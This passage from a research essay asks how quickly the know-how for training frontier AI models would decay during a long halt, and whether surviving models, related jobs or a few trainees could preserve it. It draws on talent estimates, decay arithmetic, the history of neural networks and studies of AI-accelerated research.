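All these measurements also start from the day a closed model became public. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured gap is four months, but the open developer was seven months behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 commentary, argues that Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. It also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have much better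 models that they haven't released. Outsiders can't check how much better, so the figures in the table are best read as minimums.

### How followers catch up

A developer can catch up by inventing the missing methods itself, reading about them, hiring people who know them, or distilling a rival's model. These routes provide different things, and only some would still be available to a group rebuilding AI after a long halt.

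**Reinvention** needs no help from the leader, but it takes a lot of compute because most ideas have to be tested. Epoch AI points out that the transformer, the laws that relate a model's performance to its size, and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. Some poorer laboratories, including DeepSeek, have also made important inventions. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, somebody else would have developed a model like GPT-3, or discovered the laws it was based on, about six months later.

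Meta got most of what it needed from published work. Zhang and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's published settings and relied on Megatron, Nvidia's free software for splitting a model across many chips.

Staff moves are the most direct way to pass on tacit knowledge, as the laser builders found when they exchanged people. Some researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller company Mistral. Others move towards the leaders, especially from universities to rich companies, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI therefore doubts that hiring helps the followers much more than the leaders. It has no figures on how much know-how people take with them, and nobody else seems to either. This gap is serious because some of the quick reproductions may have depended on a few well-placed recruits.

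Distillation transfers a model's abilities but not the skill of making it. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's worked answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 percent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI thinks distillation can let followers get several times as much out of their compute, which makes it more useful to them than reinvention or copying.

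Interconnects thinks distillation contributes less. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said it had only extended the later stages of training. Much of that training consists of practice tasks that a program can mark. A company cannot get these tasks, or the systems for running them, by copying a rival's answers, but it may be able to buy them, since American data companies have reportedly started selling such tasks to Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI also thinks followers have to do this kind of training themselves, so the two disagree mainly about how much distillation contributes to the rest.

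Epoch AI concludes that compute matters more than any of these. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and Epoch AI doubts that cleverness or copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend more on compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still have to work out a lot for themselves.

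This account of who leads is convincing, but it is a weaker guide to how much skill matters, because every company compared already has a lot of it. Zhipu, for example, has been training models in its GLM series since 2021. If all the competitors have experienced staff, compute will explain most of the differences between them, even though none could train a model without those staff.

### Why a long halt would be different

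Followers have been much quicker in AI than in nuclear weapons, where the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer than the United States had. One reason is that the nuclear programmes had to make their own uranium or plutonium, whereas Meta could rent its chips. We can therefore learn about the skill of training models from the AI record, but very little about the skill of making the equipment.

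This evidence also comes from people who had never stopped working in their fields. When OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek already had a cluster of working chips and engineers who trained models for a living. It released the base model for R1 that December. The four months are how long DeepSeek took to add one new stage to a system that already worked. Similarly, Baker's laboratory had studied protein structure for more than twenty years before it built RoseTTAFold.

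A group starting again after decades would have to recover everything at once, which would probably take longer than the separate delays added together. Hugging Face found its seed fault in a day because it had already ruled out almost every other cause. A team with unfamiliar software, ageing chips and no trusted earlier model could not rule out much, and a disappointing score might have several causes. The team would also have no one who remembered the old shuffling bug and no rival to hire from.

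But the skill looks quicker to learn than weapons design. Cottier's four people, with two years' experience between them, would average about six months each, whereas weapons designers thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful. Unlike weapons designers since testing ended, new AI engineers can also check their judgement often. A typical test of SmolLM3's data used 100 billion tokens, which would take about six hours on all 384 chips.

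But Cottier was describing people who had gained their six months of experience in a busy field, with colleagues to ask, and they had to match GPT-3. A better test would resemble Livermore's Nth Country Experiment. Capable engineers who had never trained a large model would get the public guides and a few hundred working chips, but no experienced colleagues or help from an AI model. Nobody seems to have tried this.

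## How many people can build leading AI models, and how fast would their number fall?

A company that wants to train a large model today can hire people who have done it before. Estimates of how many such people exist run from under 150 to hundreds of thousands, mostly because they are based on different definitions of who can do the work.

### Guesses from people who hire researchers

The low estimates come from two men who were recruiting at the time. One of them, Naveen Rao, head of generative AI at the software company Databricks, told the *Wall Street Journal* that perhaps a couple of hundred people had high-level experience of training large language models, Fortune reported in April 2024. That December, an interviewer asked Rao whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and he answered "Yeah" (The Verge, *The AI talent wars are just getting started*, 2024).

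David Luan, who then ran Amazon's AGI Lab, was more specific in an August 2025 podcast interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget, and that another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a team that already had enough of the 150. He agreed with the interviewer that the total was still less than 1,000.

These estimates are not fully independent. The same journalist interviewed both men and proposed the figure of 1,000 both times. Fortune (2025) also gives a figure of fewer than 1,000, citing several unnamed industry insiders, who may have been repeating a number they had heard from others in the industry. None of these sources described a count.

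Rao and Luan also had some stake in the number being small. Databricks had paid $1.3 billion for Rao's previous company. According to GeekWire, Amazon had hired Luan and other leaders of the start-up Adept and licensed its technology. Luan called the prices for such people "totally rational" because there were so few of them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had the opposite interest, since Meta was trying to hire away his staff with offers that he put at $100 million or more. He told CNBC on 8 August 2025 that tens or hundreds of thousands of people were probably "capable of doing this kind of work" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). But Altman was talking about people clever enough to find the remaining ideas for superintelligence, most of whom have presumably never trained a large model. Rao and Luan were mainly counting people who already had that experience, so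 all three could be right.

Luan's explanation of the shortage supports this reading. In ordinary software, one programmer can write the save function while another works on cloud storage. In training a model, every decision affects every other because all the work ends up in one set of weights, so adding people to a team soon makes it worse. Meta's core superintelligence team reportedly had about 50 members (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). In June 2026, Zuckerberg said that one or two dozen researchers could make a major advance (Çıtak (2026), in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*).

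Few people have the experience, partly because few places offer it. Luan said that some of the best researchers had started only three or four years earlier. His laboratory invited applications from physicists, mathematicians and people in quantitative finance "regardless of experience level" (Luan, in *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco*). Rao was less hopeful about the very best researchers, and compared finding one to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. But he expected the number of people who can build and run the computing systems to grow, and considered that a separate skill.

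### What anyone has counted

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks organisations by how many notable models they released in 2025. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, while the organisation in twentieth place released one. If each of the twenty had a core team of 50, like Meta's, they would total 1,000 people. This agrees only loosely with the guesses, because several of the twenty are universities or small groups whose models were far from the frontier.

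The number of people also depends on which model they would have to build. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by the start of 2027, or 10 to 80 under less likely assumptions. But by May 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ calculations, about a third of what GPT-3 took. Far more people must therefore have experience training a model on the scale of GPT-3 than training a leading one.

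Author lists give a rough idea of how many people contribute to one model. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had 31 authors in 2020, and lists have since become far longer. But companies have different rules about whom to credit, and Google's list for Gemini 2.5 clearly includes many people who could not lead a training run.

Staff numbers are harder to interpret. Epoch AI warns that a count for OpenAI includes many support staff whose equivalents at Google may not count as AI staff. Recent growth in job advertisements at the leading laboratories has been especially concentrated in technical roles that help customers use the models (Epoch AI). A laboratory could therefore double its staff without adding many people who can train a model.

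Counting people by their degrees comes closer to measuring Altman's pool. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, which the White House published in January 2025, classified people by what they had studied rather than their current job, because someone with a machine learning background who works in finance could move back to AI. It found that American job advertisements asking for AI software skills grew by 31.7 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, while the number of new PhDs in relevant subjects grew by only 2.9 percent a year.

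| What the count covers | Number | Main problem with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of Meta's Llama 3 report, 2024 | More than 500 | Includes people who did one small part |
| Authors of Google's Gemini 2.5 report, 2025 | More than 3,000 | Same, and more so |
| Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | About 26,400 | Many attendees have never trained a large model |
| Attendance at 16 AI conferences, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | About 101,000 | Counts people again at each conference |
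| AI authors and inventors in the United States, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 220,520 | Covers all of AI, including medical uses and robotics |
| American PhDs in artificial intelligence, 2022 (Council of Economic Advisers) | 205 | Most AI researchers took degrees in other subjects |
| American PhDs in computer science, 2022 (Council of Economic Advisers) | 1,484 | Many graduates work on something else |

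Stanford HAI's figures for authors and inventors leave out China, which publishes more AI research than any other country, so the world total must be considerably larger. A reasonable estimate is that about 1,000 people have the experience to lead the development of a frontier model or contribute heavily to it, several thousand have worked on part of one, and at least 100,000 know enough to learn how to build one.

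### How fast the number would fall

Suppose that all frontier training stopped and nobody new learned how to do it. The number of people who could still do the work would fall for two reasons. Some would die, retire or settle into careers they did not want to leave, and the rest would get out of practice. A simple way to combine these is to add the two yearly rates together:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀*e*^(−*rt*)

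*N*₀ is the number of capable people at the start, *t* is the number of years since, and *r* is the rate of departures plus the rate of skill depreciation. If, for illustration, departures are 8 percent a year and depreciation is 5 percent, *r* is 0.13. Neither rate comes from a measurement of AI researchers. At these rates, the number of capable people halves every 5.3 years, and a pool of 1,000 falls to 50 in about 23 years. Fifty is roughly the size of Meta's team and roughly the number of good weapons designers the United States had in the late 1980s.

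A pool of 100,000 would take about 58 years to fall to 50, only 35 years longer than a pool of 1,000. The number halves every 5.3 years, and it takes fewer than seven halvings to go from 100,000 to 1,000.

The rate of decline matters more than the size of the pool. The table keeps departures at 8 percent and varies only the rate of forgetting. Its last row uses Benkard's disputed estimate of 4 percent a month for Lockheed, which is probably far too high here. Some of Lockheed's loss came from workers leaving, so adding departures to it counts that part twice.

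| Forgetting | *r* | Time to halve | From 1,000 to 50 | From 100,000 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 8.7 years | 37 years | 95 years |
| 5 percent a year | 0.13 | 5.3 years | 23 years | 58 years |
| Lockheed's rate | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 5 years | 13 years |

The longest times in the table are impossible, because the formula has no retirement age. With 100,000 people at the start and *r* = 0.13, it gives nearly 290 remaining after 45 years, when even someone who was 22 at the halt would be 67. A large pool would therefore help even less than the formula implies.

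But people do not all leave or forget at the same rate. Suppose half of the 1,000 disappear from the pool at 20 percent a year and half at 6 percent. The average at the start is still 13 percent, but after 23 years about 130 would be left instead of 50, nearly all from the slower half. They might be people who had kept up the subject out of interest.

Adding the two rates also treats ten people who remember half of what they knew as equal to five who remember everything. That may be too pessimistic if the ten remember different halves and can work together, but it is too optimistic if they have all forgotten the same thing, as could have happened with the weapons designers.

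A team also needs a mixture of specialists. If the work had ten equally common specialisms and people survived at random, the chance that at least one specialism had nobody left would be about 5 percent with 50 survivors and about 79 percent with 20. At *r* = 0.13, the number falls from 50 to 20 in seven years, so in that time a group could go from probably having every specialism to probably lacking at least one.

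### How few trainees would prevent the loss

The picture changes a great deal if a few people keep learning. If *T* new people become capable each year, the number approaches

*N* = *T* / *r*

At that level, arrivals exactly replace losses. With *r* = 0.13, 100 newcomers a year would sustain about 770 people indefinitely. Sustaining 50 people would take six or seven newcomers a year, about 3 percent of the AI doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. The size of the original pool doesn't affect the long-run level, so with 100 newcomers a year, pools of 1,000 and 100,000 would both shrink to about 770.

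Anyone who wanted the skill to disappear would therefore have to stop nearly all training of new people, everywhere. A ban that cut the number of newcomers by 99 percent, from 1,000 a year to 10, would still leave enough to sustain a group of about 77 people with the skill.

However, the calculation assumes that newcomers become as good as the people they replace. Luan thought that recruits from physics or finance could contribute very quickly, but he wanted them to work with a few people "who have already learned all the lessons from previous training attempts". Without new runs, those lessons would get older and nobody could check whether the students had understood them. American weapons laboratories have had this difficulty since 1992, even though they never stopped hiring. Students who leave most of the work to AI systems might also learn less.

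If frontier training resumed, the numbers could recover fairly quickly. Suppose each experienced person can fully train two newcomers in four years, about as long as Luan said some of the best had needed. Fifty people would become 150 after four years and 450 after eight, if nobody left. With no veterans, the recovery would start much more slowly, because the first newcomers would have to learn from records and their own mistakes.

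### Which other jobs would preserve the skill

Many people who stopped training frontier models would probably move to related work. This could slow their forgetting, and those occupations could later supply recruits.

**Small-model work** would preserve the most know-how. Engineers would presumably still train models to filter spam, recognise speech, recommend products or predict the shapes of proteins. They would clean data, choose optimisers and work out whether a bad result came from the idea or a bug. But people who had trained only small models would have no practice with faults that appear only in longer and larger runs, like those the SmolLM3 team met.

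**Scientific computing** would preserve much of the remaining know-how. Weather forecasters, physicists and weapons laboratories run programs across thousands of chips for days or weeks. They have to split up the work, move results between machines, save their progress and find faulty computers that slow down the others. Most have never decided what data a language model should learn from, but they could teach AI researchers how to keep a large machine running.

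**Graphics programming** is a narrower but valuable skill. Chip companies developed GPUs to draw images for video games, and graphics programmers know how to keep thousands of small processors busy without making them wait for data. Rao described a former colleague, now at OpenAI, whose code runs every time one of the company's models produces an answer, and guessed that this programmer had saved OpenAI $4 billion.

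**Statisticians** know how to design experiments, and they can tell when a model has memorised its examples or when a difference between two results is probably chance. These skills would help somebody choose between training recipes, but many statisticians have never used more than one computer at a time.

Finance also employs people who combine several of these skills. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought thousands of GPUs and hired engineers to use machine learning in trading. The fund's founder started DeepSeek in 2023, and the company released R1 within two years. This is strong evidence that people can move into frontier AI from a related job, although these people joined an active field with plenty of recent papers to read.

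In the decay model, these jobs would help more by supplying newcomers than by keeping veterans in practice. If related work cut forgetting from 5 percent a year to 2.5, a pool of 1,000 people would take about 29 years to fall to 50, instead of 23. But if just seven people a year moved over from these jobs and learned to train large models, the number would never fall below 50. These newcomers would still need somewhere to learn. A law that stopped only the largest training runs would leave most of these jobs unaffected and might allow serious practice on medium-sized models. If chip-making collapsed, graphics and scientific computing would shrink too as the machines wore out.

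### Neural networks out of fashion

Neural networks have already survived a period when most researchers lost interest in them. They became popular after the 1986 paper on backpropagation, but in the second half of the 1990s many researchers moved to other methods, especially support vector machines, which sort data into categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Support vector machines were easier to train than the neural networks of the time, had a clearer mathematical theory, and often worked better on the small datasets then available.

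Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt recalled in a 2003 paper that neural networks had become unfashionable. In 2000, the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS, then called NIPS) pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, even though researchers had founded the conference partly to discuss neural networks.

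A few groups carried on. Geoffrey Hinton taught students in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs had built a network that read handwritten numbers, and banks were using it on millions of cheques a day by the late 1990s. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme under Hinton that regularly brought some of these researchers together.

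In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, worked with him on a network that won a well-known image-recognition competition. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They trained it in less than a week on two GPUs made for video games. Companies quickly began hiring people who knew the method, and in 2015 Sutskever helped found OpenAI.

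Nobody counted how many people kept working on neural networks in those years, but the case fits the arithmetic. At *r* = 0.13, half a dozen laboratories that each produced one new researcher a year could sustain a community of nearly 50 indefinitely. Professors could keep training these researchers because they had secure jobs and could choose their own subjects. Researchers who preferred support vector machines also helped by teaching statistics and optimisation and collecting datasets that anyone could use.

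The conditions were much easier than they would be under a real halt, though. Neural networks were unpopular but legal, and a student could train a respectable one on an ordinary computer. Success in 2012 also depended on new GPUs and a much larger collection of labelled images, which the small community didn't have to produce itself. People also remember this case because the field recovered, and an approach whose last few supporters retired without students would be much less famous.

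A few stubborn professors could probably keep the teaching of neural networks alive again, including most of what someone needs to know to train a small language model. They could not teach the practical side of a frontier training run in the same way. Hinton's students could do the most advanced work in their field with two graphics cards, but a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, fewer than Grok-3 took, would require about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days.

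## Can AI systems preserve the know-how without human experts?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that unwritten skills disappear with the people who have them. At the time, hardly anything except a person could hold such skills. An AI model that can do AI research may be an exception, because training has put some of the skill into its weights, which people can copy. Newcomers could use a copy to help with a training run long after the last experienced researcher had retired.

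Some evidence from office work suggests that models pick up unwritten skills. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer service agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. Novices and low-skilled workers became 34 percent more productive, while the most experienced hardly changed. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) repeats the researchers' explanation that the assistant had learned what the best agents did and passed it on to the others. This didn't require anyone to write a manual, but answering customers is very different from training a frontier model.

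### Tests of AI doing research

PaperBench, a test from 2025, measures how well AI agents can write code that reproduces the results of machine-learning papers. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent of early 2025 scored 27 percent, while human researchers scored 41 percent on the same papers. The survey found no later results, so those scores are well out of date. Another test, MLE-bench, sets agents tasks from machine-learning competitions. The top agent scored 17 percent in October 2024, and by February 2026 the record was 64 percent.

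A newer test, FrontierCS 2, comes closer to the question of lost knowledge. Researchers at Berkeley took 48 computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, leaving everything around it in place. An agent then had five hours, without the internet, to write a replacement that beat the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded for 28 papers and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 22. The ELIZA team did something similar when it worked out the missing LETTER function from the surrounding program, but the agents also had to improve on the missing code.

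The models' training data may have included some of these papers. That would be a flaw in a test of originality, but it matters less in a test of preservation, where retaining a paper's content counts as preserving it.

Other results are much poorer. In October 2026, 黄 (2026) reported in *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* that ten models all did badly at reproducing papers in a test called PaperBenchX. On the same day, 允中 (2026) reported a reproduction rate as low as 13.98 percent in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？*. Filling one gap in a working program seems much easier than rebuilding a whole study.

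Models are also weaker at judgement, the skill that weapons designers said their computer codes lacked. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI ability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the resulting tests useful. Developers improve models mainly by rewarding success that a program can check, and no program can quickly check whether a research direction is good. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

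The software around a model also affects how well it does research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes two research systems that used Claude Opus 4.8. Experts rejected both papers from one system, but reviewers judged the other's papers about as good as accepted conference papers. Anyone who wanted to preserve a model's research ability would therefore have to keep the surrounding software as well as the weights.

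All the scores given for named models are for closed models, but open-weight models are the most likely to survive. Nobody seems to have published open-weight results for FrontierCS 2. On general tests in 2026, open models were between four and ten months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag applies to research, the best open models of December 2026 are at least about as good as the closed models of February, which had reached 64 percent on MLE-bench. This is only an inference, and open models may lag further on long research tasks than on short questions.

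No published test measures whether a model can make up for missing experts. The trial proposed earlier, in which newcomers get only guides and chips, could include a second group that also has an open-weight model. The difference in how long the two groups took would be a fair estimate of how much know-how the model contains.

### What happens inside the companies

The leading laboratories use their models on AI research every day. METR's *Notes* cite a report from Anthropic that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. That increase may overstate the gain in progress, since some of the code may be worth little. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from this figure that individual researchers get more than twice as much done, but colleagues at METR disagreed.

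METR then spent months inside Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of an AI laboratory so far. It found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

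Staff told METR informally that the models made them about twelve times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a twelvefold gain in labour could produce only a doubling of progress. Part of the progress comes from using more compute, so if better methods account for the whole speed-up, they must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *C*. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

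√(*L* × *C*)

To triple the pace with the same compute, a company would need nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because each new method is harder to find than the last. The match with what staff said is encouraging but not strong confirmation. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and warned that people struggle to judge such effects.

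The formula also implies that a group trying to rebuild AI with a hundredth of the compute for experiments would need a hundred times the labour to keep up the same pace. Copies of a model could supply labour, but they would have to run on the same scarce chips as the experiments.

Outsiders cannot check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's speed-up came a year later and might have the same cause. METR saw internal data that could rule this out, but it could not publish its reasons.

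OpenAI has released a different kind of evidence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average error on text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, and so on for all *n* tokens. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for these models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by 2 percent a year at first and then by 17 percent.

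This could mean that AI systems had begun to find better training methods. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that account, people did most of the work. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that the sample of text was small, and mentions a suspicion that the change in slope comes from how OpenAI measured it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December, notes that loss leaves out everything a model learns in later training.

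The loss figures are therefore good evidence of faster progress, but they don't reliably show who was responsible. They also bear on tacit knowledge, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of training. The lower loss means the newer models were better at predicting what its engineers would write next, so the weights presumably contain some of those engineers' habits, even if nobody ever described them.

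### Recovering source code from finished programs

AI systems can also recover explicit knowledge that people have lost or kept secret. For example, programmers write a video game in source code, which a program called a compiler turns into machine instructions. The compiler removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. Companies usually sell only the compiled game, and some have lost the source code.

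For years, hobbyists have rebuilt the source code of video games by hand. A volunteer takes one small piece of a game, guesses what its source might have been, runs the guess through the compiler originally used for the game, and compares the result with the game's own instructions. If the two match exactly, the guess is good enough. A large game has thousands of such pieces, so a team could spend years on it.

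By October 2026 hobbyists were handing this work to AI. That month, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers followed one another's projects, was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check each attempt against the original. An agent can fail hundreds of times without a person having to review each failure, and it can work on each piece more or less separately.

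The finished game also contains everything the machine needs to run it. But the explanation, such as why a programmer chose one method over another, is lost, and the matching test cannot recover it.

Few of these advantages apply to a lost training recipe. Someone who had a model's weights and guessed at the recipe would have to train another model to test the guess, and even the right recipe would not normally produce the same weights, because training is partly random. Similarly, engineers can photograph a finished chip's layers under a microscope, but the pictures do not show how to run the factory that made the chip. AI therefore makes lost software much easier to recover, but helps less with the parts of AI that were already hardest to rebuild.

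### What the models lack

A stored model keeps its abilities without practice. In the formula that Benkard used for Lockheed, its retention factor is 1 as long as somebody keeps copying the file. But it needs chips and power to run. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 chip has 80, so running one copy takes at least 13 chips. That is a tiny fraction of what a frontier training run needs. A group with a single rack of old machines could consult a model long before it could train one, although one copy would not get through much research.

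The model would also lack whatever was missing from its training data. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers know which small adjustments make a procedure work and which attempts failed, but that scientific papers leave both out. It cites a 2016 study in which a program trained partly on chemists' unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. The failures held useful information that readers of the published literature could not have found.

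Their argument is about natural science, where an experiment may take months, and they accept that AI does better in fields such as mathematics, where results can be checked quickly. AI research is somewhere in between. A laboratory could train a model on its own logs and failed experiments, and some probably do. But those models and logs are private, so the open models that survive may contain only what was published.

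Running more copies of a model doesn't fill the gaps in its knowledge, because every copy has the same gaps. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four developers, some of them open-weight, to propose scientific hypotheses, even these different models converged on similar ideas. As a store of knowledge, a thousand copies of one model are therefore closer to one very hard-working expert than to a community of a thousand researchers, who remember different things and disagree.

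Chip-making is probably the weakest area. In *Academia x Industry*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how much chip designers keep in their heads, such as why a design may safely break a timing rule or how to get round a power problem in a particular manufacturing process. Younger engineers used to pick up some of this while reviewing designs or fixing bugs with older ones. The paper warns that if AI agents do that work, anything the older engineers never recorded disappears when they leave, and "no amount of model improvement can recover the lost expertise". That goes a little too far, since Los Alamos did rediscover what was missing from the Fogbank process, though it did so through experiments and had a factory to run them in.

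Chip companies also keep their designs and test records confidential, so a model has far less to learn from than it does in ordinary software. This work is also about design, most of which happens on computers. The technicians TSMC flew to Arizona, by contrast, were skilled with particular machines. A language model may know in general how an EUV machine works, but it cannot polish the mirrors, and nobody has shown that it could teach a beginner to do so.

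### When people stop learning

The volunteers at decomp.dev learned how compilers work by rebuilding games piece by piece. Once an agent does the rebuilding, newcomers have less reason to learn how compilers work. The same could happen to AI researchers, weakening human know-how while that of AI systems grows.

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models mathematically how this could happen. Everyone in the model works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices do routine tasks beside experts whom they meet at random. When they become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they met or the quality of their own best idea, whichever is higher. If machines take over routine tasks, novices meet fewer experts, so they are less likely to meet a very good one.

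In this model, companies automate too much because they gain from cheaper work now, while the loss falls on people who will be experts decades later. The economy ends up in one of three conditions, depending on how cheap the machines are and how much skill exists at the start. When machines are expensive, novices keep learning and growth is fastest. When they are moderately cheap, some learning continues and growth is slower. If automation goes far enough, skill gradually erodes and growth stops.

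Ide estimates the loss in yearly growth, in percentage points, as

Δ*g* = 100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *ax*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)]

If machines take over 5 percent of entry-level tasks (*a*), annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. If they take over 30 percent, it falls by about 0.35 points, which within 20 years more than cancels the initial gain from using AI. These estimates use a baseline growth rate (*g*) of 2 percent, with 65 percent of growth (*x*) coming from passing on tacit knowledge. Each period (*T*) lasts 20 years, and the measure of inequality in experts' skills (θ) is set at 0.5.

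Ide calls these rough illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that AI only replaces novices and never helps anyone invent things. Ide also considers AI "co-pilots" that advise experts who learned too little when they were young. The co-pilots repair some of the damage, but they also give novices less reason to learn, since help will be available later.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar reach a similar result with a different argument, summarised in MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). People need general knowledge of a subject as well as facts about their own situation, and they normally learn both at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes one program and may also post the solution online, where it helps others. If an AI agent fixes the bug, the programmer has no reason to track it down or post the solution. General knowledge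 goes out of date, so people must keep learning to maintain it. If it falls below a certain level, learning becomes less worthwhile, so fewer people learn and general knowledge falls further until little is left.

In this model, AI leaves people better off when it is moderately accurate but can leave them worse off when it is very accurate. The risk is smaller if people share what they learn widely or if AI adds new knowledge itself, though AI's contribution would have to be very strong to prevent any decline. That contribution could well be strong in AI research, where AI systems already do a great deal, but knowledge that only those systems use would not help people.

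Both models are theoretical, and there is less evidence on actual skills. Brookings reports that since generative AI became widely available, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 16 percent relative to other workers, while older people in the same occupations have kept their jobs. Young people therefore have fewer places to learn, which may or may not make them less skilled. Ide cites research in which junior surgeons and finance workers became less skilled after their workplaces automated. Lee and colleagues say that students and chip designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI's solution works.

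However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer service agents who had used the AI assistant kept some of their improvement when it was temporarily unavailable, so they had evidently learned from it. A patient AI tutor might train researchers faster than a busy colleague could. The Brookings author, a university professor, agrees that this is possible but sees students asking for answers rather than lessons. Nobody appears to have measured whether AI researchers who rely on models are losing the ability to work without them.

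### With the systems running and with them off

The know-how would now disappear only if people lost it and every capable AI system was lost too. Suppose that over the next few decades people have a 10 percent chance of losing the know-how if they never come to rely on AI, and a 50 percent chance if they do. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance of losing every capable AI system. If these risks are independent, reliance on AI reduces the chance of losing the know-how altogether from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. But if people come to rely on AI and somebody then switches off all the systems for good, the chance is 50 percent.

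These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. AI makes the know-how safer overall as long as the chance of losing the machines is smaller than the first human risk divided by the second, which is 20 percent here. The risks are probably not independent, though. For instance, a collapse in chip production would stop the models and leave people with less equipment to practise on.

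The earlier arithmetic on the number of experts suggests how much time people would have. With losses of 13 percent a year, a pool of 1,000 needs 130 newcomers annually to stay that size. If AI does most of the junior work and companies train only 13 people a year, the pool shrinks to about 167 after twenty years. Meanwhile, the models might be better than ever, so nobody would have an obvious reason to worry.

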